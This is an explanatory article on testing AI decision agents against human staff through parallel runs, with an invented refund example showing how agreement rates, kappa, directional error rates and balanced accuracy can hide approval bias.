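# Finding systematic bias behind a high AI-human agreement rate: sorting disagreements and reviewing them with domain experts

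## What is compared when an AI agent is tested against people

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that can read documents, look up records and act on what it finds. Companies have begun to use agents to approve or reject requests, such as those for refunds, insurance payouts, expenses or loans. Clerks, adjusters and moderators used to make these decisions alone. Before a company lets an agent decide without a person, it wants evidence that the agent decides as its staff would. The simplest way to get that evidence is to give the agent and the staff the same cases and count how often they agree.

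The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the agent and the staff reach the same decision. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to understand. But an agent can agree with the staff on nearly every case and still repeatedly make the same kind of mistake with one group of customers. Finding such mistakes requires sorting the disagreements by group and cause, and having domain experts review a sample of cases.

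Agents of this kind are already on sale. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, a help page for its expense software, describes settings that let a business have the agent approve any expense below, say, $1,000 on its own and send every expense it would reject to a person. With those settings, nobody checks the small approvals, so an agent that approved too readily could go unnoticed for longer than one that was too strict.

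### The parallel run

In a parallel run, which engineers call shadow mode, the agent decides real cases alongside staff, but its decisions are logged and don't take effect. Staff work as usual, and customers hear only from them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for a smaller company's first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline" because it reveals missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make unnoticed.

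Hospitals also run this test, which they call a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes the kidney swell, in infants. On earlier data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, where 1.0 means it separates sick from healthy patients perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. On new patients, its AUC was 0.50, but no doctor relied on its predictions because they were hidden during the trial. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

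The term "shadow test" can mislead because its meaning varies. In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, it means running a new version of an agent alongside the current one and comparing the two. This is a useful check before an upgrade, but it doesn't show how either version compares with people.

At the end of a parallel run, somebody has to decide whether the agent may act. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, bases that decision on a record of how often people overrode or rejected the agent's work, how often the agent abstained or escalated, and what incidents occurred. A person still signs off, and the protocol leaves each field to set its own acceptable level of risk. The agreement rate is the obvious summary figure for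 the person signing off.

### An invented example: refund requests at a retailer

Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent alongside its customer-service staff for 10,000 refund requests. The retailer and all its numbers are invented. A staff member approves or rejects each request as usual, and that decision stands. The agent gets the same request and also approves or rejects it. The retailer then compares the agent's decision with the staff member's, which is called the reference decision.

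| Invented refund example | Staff approve | Staff reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent approves** | 7,120 | 320 | 7,440 |
| **Agent rejects** | 180 | 2,380 | 2,560 |
| **Total** | 7,300 | 2,700 | 10,000 |

The agent and staff both approve 7,120 requests and both reject 2,380, so they match on 9,500 out of 10,000, an agreement rate of 95%. The calculation is the same wherever two parties give yes-or-no answers. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), which studies whether language models allow or deny access to data as people would, calculates its agreement score by dividing the number of matching decisions by the number of tasks.

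The agent and the staff member disagree on the other 500 requests. The agent approves 320 that the staff member rejects (agent-only approvals) and rejects 180 that the staff member approves (human-only approvals). The direction matters to the retailer because using the agent's decisions would mean paying out money that staff would have kept in the first case and turning away customers whom staff would have paid in the second.

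The approval gap puts the direction into one number. It is the agent's approval rate minus the staff's on the same cases, here 74.4% minus 73.0%, or 1.4 percentage points. Because the requests that both approve cancel out, the same figure comes from the disagreements alone:

approval gap = (agent-only approvals − human-only approvals) / all cases = (320 − 180) / 10,000 = 1.4%

With 250 disagreements of each kind, the agreement rate would still be 95% and the gap would be zero. If all 500 were agent-only approvals, the rate would again be 95%, but the gap would be 5 points. A positive gap is a sign of approval bias, a consistent tendency to approve cases that expert review finds should be rejected, but it isn't proof, because the staff may be rejecting cases they should approve.

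The comparisons above cover only final answers. An agent and a person can approve the same claim for different reasons, and one of those reasons can be wrong. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 insurance claims and scored the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. The best model got 95.48% of the individual rule judgments right, but no model got every applicable rule right in more than 36.90% of claims, and some correct payouts were based on faulty intermediate judgments. An agent that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning may fail on a slightly different case.

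The table leaves out two things a manager at the retailer needs to know. A manager who saw the 95% figure might well be inclined to let the agent decide alone.

The overall agreement rate is 95% whether the 500 disagreements are spread evenly or concentrated in one segment, a group of cases that share a feature such as customer type, region, language or claim size. If they are spread evenly, the agent and staff differ on about 5% of requests in every segment, which may be tolerable. If all 500 fall in a segment of 1,000 requests, the two differ on half of that segment. Real agreement rates do vary by segment. In the access-control study, agreement with the majority of users ranged from 75% to 89% depending on the model, but only from 50% to 67% on sensitive requests.

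The other is who was right in each of the 500 cases.

### A human decision is a reference, not the truth

The 500 disagreements may not all be mistakes by the agent. Regulators of medical tests have written rules against making the same assumption. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US agency that oversees medical devices, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Anything else a new test is compared with, such as an older test already on the market, is only a comparator. A manufacturer may report how accurate the new test is if it was compared with a reference standard. Otherwise, the manufacturer may report only how often the new test and the comparator agree.

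A staff member's decision on a refund belongs in the second class, despite the word "reference" in "reference decision". Staff overlook documents, and they read the same policy differently. They may also know something that the agent does not, such as an unwritten rule that everyone in the department follows. So a disagreement can mean that the agent erred, that the person erred, or that the two were working to different standards. Agreement will be poor whether a new test is better or worse than the comparator, and FDA says "There is no statistical solution" to telling these two situations apart.

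If each request in the refund table has one right answer, exactly one party is wrong in each disagreement. If the 9,500 matches also contain no errors, the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 0%, with the staff wrong in all 500 disagreements, to 5%, with the agent wrong in all 500. The table would be the same across that whole range. The first assumption fails wherever the policy allows two defensible answers. The second is doubtful because the agent and the staff can give the same wrong answer, for example when the agent has learned the staff's mistakes.

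Human decisions are an imperfect yardstick because even experts disagree with one another. For *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of claims experts independently reviewed a sample of the cases, using complete files and explicit rules, and agreed within the pairs on 91.54% and 91.30%. Content moderators do about as well or slightly worse. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared language models with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky, which it treated as ground truth. On whether a post was rude, the models matched the service on 84% to 91% of posts, and the human moderators in the study matched one another on 83% to 92%, so the models disagreed with the service about as much as people disagreed among themselves. The invented retailer has no such figure for its own staff, and without one it's hard to say whether 95% is good.

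A company can choose a better reference than one employee's decision. The access-control study used the majority vote of many users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how much of what users see breaks the rules. Pinterest checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three people and against a set of cases labelled by policy specialists, and it puts a new measurement into service only if the differences stay within limits fixed for that policy. A majority vote removes one person's slips but does little about a habit that all three share, which is a reason to bring in specialists as well.

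Often no test can settle a refund dispute the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. The closest substitute is the considered judgment of domain experts, who know the policy and its purpose best. A calibration review is a periodic session in which these experts judge a sample of cases independently, compare results and agree on the standard.

The name can be confusing because "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning, where a model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense for a method of adjusting the confidence of mortgage agents. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) also uses it this way when it calls its models for marking French essays well calibrated. The two meanings have little to do with each other, since a model's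 confidence can perfectly match how often it agrees with staff even when the staff are mistaken.

### Where people make such comparisons

Content moderation has gone furthest in handing decisions to AI. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the company planned to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta defends the change by saying its models make 13% fewer errors than humans, while an insider objects that they still remove harmless posts. An agreement rate cannot produce a figure like Meta's. It counts every disagreement with a moderator as the model's error, so the model can at best tie. To find that the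 model makes fewer errors, someone has to judge both its decisions and the moderators'.

Regulators in 12 US states are piloting a tool for assessing how insurers use AI in claims and other work, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. In credit, Toles and colleagues note that lenders began using AI mortgage agents beside loan officers before any public benchmark for them existed. On the benchmark they built, the best commercial models reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 80.8%, and the models drew unwarranted conclusions about foreignness from non-English names. In *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025), three experts assessed a model's small-business loan decisions on 70 samples. With so few cases, a problem confined to one kind of borrower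 would be easy to miss.

Researchers have been carefully measuring agreement between machines and people for longest in essay marking. Because essays are marked on a scale, they distinguish exact agreement, where the machine and the human give the same mark, from adjacent agreement, where the marks are within one point of each other. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports both, along with a measure that corrects for agreement by chance.

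Elsewhere, the raw agreement rate is often the only measure available. AI models now routinely grade the output of other AI models, and developers check these "judges" against human verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that the field still relies on exact match, the agreement rate with no correction for chance, to validate them. Medicine has a related weakness, even though doctors can often establish the truth afterwards. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials and found that nearly all reported technical performance scores, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was actually true in the clinic.

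*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) shows that a human reference can be just one person's labels. Two annotators both labelled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8% of them, and took that as sufficient for each to continue labelling alone. Three AI judges then agreed with the first annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, which the researchers attributed to the model applying a stricter criterion to borderline cases. That explanation is plausible, but the agreement rate alone is equally consistent with a careless model or a lenient annotator.

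## Recording both decisions so that they can be compared

To tell a careless agent from a lenient employee later, a company has to rely mostly on what it recorded while both were deciding. It has to plan these records before the parallel run starts, because employees can't decide independently once they have seen the agent's answer, and few people can explain months later why they approved a particular refund.

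### Keeping the staff member's decision independent

People who see a recommendation before they decide tend to adopt it, which raises the agreement rate even though the agent is no better. This behavior is related to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, and to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives.

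Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing people a model's suggestions can inflate its score. They had crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme, five people to a quote, and took the majority view. Unaided, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the same quotes. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored the same answers against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The themes left a lot of room for interpretation, so a refund desk with clear rules would probably see a smaller increase.

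Seeing an AI's answer can sway even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Wrong advice overturned a previously correct judgment at a rate of about 7%, and the AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms with a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in which planting errors in half of ChatGPT's recommendations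 lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points, even though every doctor had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could ignore the advice.

Other evidence suggests that professionals doing their own work are harder to sway. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested domain experts on realistic tasks, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found US military cadets less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for refund clerks. In a parallel run, the company doesn't need to know how large the effect is, because it can hide the agent's answer from the clerks.

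Hiding the agent's answer is harder when the agent already advises staff. The next best design is to have people give their own answer, see the advice, and then have a chance to change their minds, as Kahn and colleagues did in their experiment. The company should compare the agent's answer with the person's first answer. The order matters. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of product reviews swayed shoppers more when they read it before the reviews than after.

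For the same reason, a low override rate is poor evidence that an agent decides as staff would. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that when clinicians rarely edit an AI's drafts, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be checking them carefully. The errors that reviewers miss also tend to be the ones that matter for policy decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures supposedly extracted by an AI. They caught 82% of mistyped values but only 31% of errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the rules for what counts.

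### How a recommendation changes the evidence people ask for

A recommendation can alter people's decisions without making them less accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed this using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true cases from false ones from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. Let H be the share of true cases a person accepts, F the share of false cases the person accepts, and Z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

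sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A lower c means that the person says yes on weaker evidence.

The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that contained misleading clues. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, shown alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainties, which the researchers call a hypothesis-driven approach.

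The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but their criterion did differ. Compared with the unaided group, it was lower by 0.19 for people who saw a bare recommendation, 0.21 for those who also had the exploration tools and 0.34 for those who also saw an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion did not differ significantly from the unaided group's, but this group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their criterion was no more stable.

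A hypothetical reviewer handles equal numbers of valid and invalid claims and approves 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. If the criterion drops by 0.19 and sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer approves about 85% of the valid claims and 26% of the invalid ones. Accuracy is still about 80%, but the approval rate rises from 50% to 55%.

The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show that claims staff would shift by as much, or towards approval. But it gives reason to doubt that adding an explanation makes a visible recommendation safe, since the group that saw an explanation shifted most. A company that checked only its reviewers' accuracy could miss such a shift.

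### What to log for each case

The two decisions are enough to calculate an agreement rate. Explaining a disagreement takes more.

| What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The documents and data each side saw, as they stood at the time | A difference in evidence looks like a difference in judgment |
| Each side's reason, with the passage or fact it relied on | Reviewers have to guess which rule was in dispute |
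| The policy version each side applied | A rule change looks like an error |
| The agent version: model, instructions and tools | Errors from an old version count against the new one |
| Segment fields, such as customer type, region, language and claim size | A problem in one group stays hidden in the total |
| Whether the staff member used information outside the record, and what it was | A well-informed decision looks like a careless one |
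| The time, the order of cases, and whether the staff member had seen the agent's answer | Nobody can check that the two decisions were independent |

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer asks for a refund 34 days after a purchase, and the agent's copy of the policy sets a 30-day limit. The agent rejects the request and the staff member approves it. The staff member may have miscounted the days, a colleague may have promised the customer by phone that a late return would be fine, or the retailer may have extended the limit to 45 days the week before without updating the agent. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but a log with only the request and the two decisions is consistent with all three. Recording the policy version would confirm or rule out the extended limit, and a note about the phone call would do the same for the promise. Without these records, someone would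 have to ask the staff member, who by then may only be able to guess.

The field for outside information is easy to leave out because the agent has no equivalent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI checks on US food-benefit cases, assumes that the AI can catch data-entry errors but not all other kinds, because it reads only the case file.

Kaizo's *Shadow Scoring*, a software vendor's guide, recommends logging the evidence the human reviewer pointed to, which is more useful than a general comment. But if staff have to write a reason only when they reject, approving becomes the easier choice. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when flagging one meant typing in the correct value, so the form should ask for the same amount of work to approve as to reject. The agent will always supply a fluent reason, but Worledge, Bensouda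 Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, cite research showing that a language model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Their tool, built for a Los Angeles court, quotes the lines in the case file that support each recommendation, so a person can check them.

AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* advises keeping prompts, test data and scoring rubrics under version control. Changing one line of the prompt can alter many decisions, so the log should record the prompt version as well as the model's name.

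### Two baselines: staff against staff, and the agent against itself

The first baseline for the invented retailer's 95% agreement rate is how often two staff members agree with each other. The company doesn't have this figure yet, so it gives a random sample of cases to a second staff member, who sees neither the first decision nor the agent's. If staff agree with one another on 95% of requests, the agent differs from them about as often as a colleague would. If they agree on 99%, it differs five times as often. Equal rates still wouldn't make the agent equivalent to a colleague, because staff may differ in both directions while the agent always errs towards approval.

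The second decision should come from ordinary working conditions. In the court study by Worledge and colleagues, law students who checked debt cases against seven legal requirements agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. They had detailed guidelines and took about 14 minutes per case. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case and may well agree less often.

The other baseline is how often the agent agrees with itself when it gets the same case again. Language models can give different answers to identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models used as judges repeated their own verdict 86% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on one benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) reports that an agent that screens carers for home-care shifts agreed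 with itself 72.7% of the time.

Self-agreement helps to explain the invented retailer's 500 disagreements. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of matching the staff member on every request. Two runs then give the same answer with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. This is the minimum for an agent whose true agreement rate is 95%, because self-agreement is higher if the chance varies from one request to another. A rerun would produce about 500 disagreements whatever the self-agreement rate. If that rate is close to 90.5%, the disagreements are mostly noise, and nearly all of the new ones would be on different requests. They would be on the same requests if the rate is close to 100%, and there is then a stable cause to look for.

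Simple reruns can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Norman and colleagues found that many models were highly consistent when given the same comparison again, but reversed between 2% and 38% of their verdicts when the two options were swapped. Neighbouring cases can also affect a decision. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated research proposals in batches and accepted 73.0% of those that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. It is safer to give the agent each case in a fresh session and to rerun some cases with the documents in a different order.

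High self-agreement doesn't show that the agent is right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two models, and the one that agreed with itself more often (97.3% of cases against 92.3%) matched human ratings less well. Self-agreement can also differ between segments. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model that labelled stories in five African languages agreed with itself on 91% of categories in Hausa but 76% in Xichangana.

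### Live cases, past cases and the length of the run

Past cases are plentiful and easy to collect, and the agent can't have influenced decisions that staff made before it existed. But old files rarely include reasons or policy versions. They may also contain notes that staff wrote afterward, which reveal the decision to the agent.

The old decisions may be poor as well. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. The researchers therefore relabelled the cases instead of testing their tool against the court's decisions.

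Live cases give the agent the mix of requests it will face in use. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, calls tests on past data necessary but incomplete, because they can substantially overstate how reliable a system will be in use. It is sensible to test on past cases first, to find major faults with little effort, and then base the deployment decision on a live run.

There is no standard length for such a run. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a 2026 review found no formal guidance for silent trials even in healthcare. The number of cases in the smallest segment the company cares about is a better basis for choosing the length than the total number of requests. For an agreement rate A measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). If the rate is 95% on 10,000 requests, the margin is 0.4 percentage points. A segment that makes up 1% of those requests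 has only 100 cases, and at the same rate its margin is 4.3 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 456 cases, and so a run of about 45,600 requests.

Few companies will wait that long for one segment. They can oversample it by adding past cases from that segment or by sending more of its live cases to a second staff member. The overall agreement rate then needs to be reweighted by each segment's share of real requests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a segment makes up 1% of real requests but 20% of the sample, and that agreement is 70% there and 96% elsewhere. The overall rate is 90.8% in the raw sample and 95.7% after reweighting.

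The dates of a run matter as well as the number of cases. For example, a run that ends before the holiday season includes none of the gift returns that follow it. If the agent or the policy changes during the run, the results from before and after the change belong in separate tables, because a combined agreement rate wouldn't accurately describe either version.

### Holding data about customer groups

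To find an error that affects one group, the company has to know who belongs to that group, but privacy rules may limit what data it can collect or keep. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes fairness checks across demographic groups as a core requirement of ethics boards for shadow-mode studies. But a retailer may have no lawful reason to record a customer's ethnicity. The law differs by country and sector, so the company needs legal advice before the run begins.

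*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital evaluation, anonymised all its data. In a parallel run, full anonymisation means that nobody can go back to the original file or ask the staff member what happened. Replacing names with codes and storing the key separately keeps both possible, though the data then remain personal and need protection. A practitioner's blog, negiadventures' *Shadow mode AI feature rollouts*, advises removing personal details before they reach the log and keeping logs only briefly. Before removing these details, the company should copy out the segment fields it is allowed to keep, and it should hold the log long enough for the expert review.

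Some checks don't need group data. Worledge and colleagues changed the defendants' names in their court cases to ones that people associate with different races and genders, and found no meaningful difference in their tool's accuracy. A retailer could likewise change the names on refund requests and rerun its agent. This would show whether the agent reacts to names, but not whether it mishandles a kind of purchase or document that is common in one group.

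## What the overall agreement rate can and cannot show

The invented retailer now has two independent decisions on each of 10,000 refund requests, which match in 95% of cases. Anyone can easily recompute this figure from the log without expert judgment.

A low rate would be informative by itself. If the agent and the staff agreed on only 70% of requests, letting the agent decide would change the outcome for three customers in ten. The retailer would know not to let the agent decide yet, even before finding out who was right. A sudden fall in the rate would also be informative, because it suggests that the agent, the policy or the mix of requests has changed.

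A high agreement rate limits the gap between the agent's approval rate and the staff's. The gap can't exceed the share of cases on which they disagree, so at 95% agreement it is at most 5 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 automatic markers of trivia answers, 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules. It reports that some agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave total scores more than 10 points away from the human scores. Both figures can't be true of right-or-wrong verdicts on the same answers, so they presumably come from different averages.

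The limit applies only to the total, so the gap can be much larger within a small segment. Even 5 points of a large refund budget is a lot of money.

### How prevalence inflates agreement

Prevalence is the share of cases with a given answer, here the share of requests that deserve approval. If 95% of requests deserve approval and the staff decide every request correctly, a program that approves everything without reading it will agree with the staff 95% of the time, even though it pays every fraudulent claim.

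Staff at the invented retailer approve 73% of requests, so a program that approves every request would agree with them 73% of the time. The agent's 95% is a real improvement on that. If staff approved 95% of requests, the same score would be no better than approving every request. Before interpreting an agreement rate, a company should calculate the rate it would get by always giving the more common answer.

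In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This agreeableness bias, as the researchers call it, is easy to miss in the overall agreement rate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A model that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would agree with the experts 90.7% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time.

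Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Newer models may be less lenient, but a high overall agreement rate can hide leniency in any model, and at any refund desk that approves most requests.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each gives each answer.

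To calculate it for the refund example, imagine that the agent and the staff decide at random but keep their actual approval rates, 74.4% and 73.0%. They would both approve 0.744 × 0.730 = 54.3% of requests and both reject 0.256 × 0.270 = 6.9%. Their expected agreement, p_e, is the sum, 0.612. Their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.950. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

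κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.950 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) = 0.87

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that approves everything gets 0 at any prevalence, because its observed agreement equals its expected agreement. Kappa is also low for the agreeable model in the last example, which gets 0.24 despite being right 90.7% of the time.

For the refund agent, though, kappa looks as good as the agreement rate. Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Kappa is also of very little use for finding the direction of the disagreements. The table keeps the staff's decisions fixed and divides the 500 disagreements in three different ways.

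| Invented refund example: the 500 disagreements | Agreement rate | Kappa | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 agent-only approvals | 95% | 0.87 | +5.0 points |
| 320 agent-only and 180 human-only approvals | 95% | 0.87 | +1.4 points |
| 500 human-only approvals | 95% | 0.88 | −5.0 points |

An agent that approves 500 requests too many, by the staff's standard, gets almost the same kappa as one that rejects 500 too many.

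### Kappa depends on prevalence too

Kappa removes one effect of prevalence but introduces another. The refund agent approves 11.9% of the requests that staff reject and rejects 2.5% of those that staff approve. The results below keep those two rates fixed and vary the share of requests that staff approve.

| Share that staff approve | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.8% | 0.86 |
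| 73% (the invented retailer) | 95.0% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 97.1% | 0.73 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 0.40 |

The agent distinguishes requests equally well in every row, but as approvals become more common, its agreement rate rises and its kappa eventually drops sharply. When almost every answer is an approval, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100%, so a few disagreements account for most of the small remainder.

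In a test described in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. On five other items, every rater gave the same answer for every extract, so kappa couldn't be calculated.

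Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, make the strongest case for the plain agreement rate. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they could estimate how much of the agreement was genuine and how much came from guessing. They compared seven statistics with the genuine agreement in 384 rating sessions, each assembled from 100 pairs of ratings. The plain agreement rate predicted genuine agreement best, accounting for 84% of its variation between sessions, compared with 31% for kappa. It overestimated genuine agreement by 13 points on average, while kappa underestimated it by about 32. In the sessions where 99% of the items had the same answer, kappa averaged 0.04, although genuine agreement averaged 0.56.

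Zhao and colleagues think they got this result because kappa assumes that people guess as much as they can, whereas real raters guess reluctantly and only when a case is hard. They call for further experiments before anyone relies on the result. Their raters also had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the experiment shows little about an agent that is biased towards approval.

Other corrections for chance may not help much. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with a similar measure, Scott's pi, because of kappa's known theoretical problems, but Zhao and colleagues found that the two performed equally badly in the bar experiment. A company can reasonably use the agreement rate to compare two agents on the same cases, and kappa to check whether an agent does better than always giving the most common answer. It shouldn't compare either figure with one from a company that has a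 different approval rate.

### Error rates in each direction

The refund table contains more useful figures than either of these summaries:

share of staff rejections that the agent approves = 320 / 2,700 = 11.9%

share of staff approvals that the agent rejects = 180 / 7,300 = 2.5%

The 95% margins of error are about 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points, so the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance. A manager comfortable with 95% agreement may be less comfortable after learning that the agent would pay about one in eight claims that staff turn down.

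The FDA recommends that makers of medical tests report agreement in both directions, with margins of error, alongside the full table. When a test is compared with another imperfect test, the FDA calls these two figures positive and negative percent agreement. For the refund agent, they are 97.5% and 88.1%. The FDA discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone, because either can look good when agreement in one direction is very low.

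The disagreement rate depends on the denominator. Staff would have rejected 320 of the agent's 7,440 approvals, so a vendor could truthfully say that staff would dispute 4.3% of the agent's payouts. A skeptical buyer could use the same 320 cases to say that the agent would approve 11.9% of the cases staff would reject.

The two error rates also need to be read with the approval gap, because an agent can have a higher error rate on rejections without leaning towards approval overall. If the 500 disagreements were split evenly, the gap would be zero, but the agent would still approve 9.3% of the requests staff reject and reject 3.4% of those they approve. The rates differ because staff reject fewer requests than they approve, so the same number of disagreements is a larger share of the rejections.

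The rates are useful for predicting what will happen when conditions change. Let x be the share of requests that staff approve. Then:

agent's approval rate = 0.975x + 0.119(1 − x)

Suppose a wave of fraud lowers x from 73% to 63% while the agent's two rates stay the same. The agent's approval rate falls only from 74.4% to 65.8%, so the approval gap doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 points even though the agent hasn't changed.

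### The case for balanced accuracy

A company can rank several agents more easily with one number than with two rates. Balanced accuracy averages the share of approvals and the share of rejections that an agent gets right. For the refund agent, measured against the staff's decisions, it is (97.5% + 88.1%) / 2 = 92.8%. It stays at 92.8% in every row of the prevalence table above, and the program that approves everything always scores 50%.

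Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for it as the main measure for choosing an AI judge. Their reasoning starts from an equation like the one for the agent's approval rate. When the true share of some behavior changes, the share that a judge measures changes by a smaller amount, and the ratio between the two is:

J = share of true cases the judge accepts − share of false cases the judge accepts

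This ratio is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. A judge with higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of any real difference between the systems it measures.

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 items broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless items, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy (89.5% against 84.7%), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked a set of AI models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulated judges had completely random error rates, so many were worse than any a company would consider. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be different among good judges.

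Balanced accuracy gives more weight to each error on the rarer class. Harmless items were 11 times as common as violations in the example, so one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms. At the invented retailer, one agent-only approval counts as much as 2.7 human-only approvals. A retailer that cares more about losing good customers than about the occasional undeserved refund would want different weights. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error rate is higher, since an agent with the two rates swapped would get the same score. It is a reasonable way to rank agents, but the decision to deploy one should be based on the two rates themselves.

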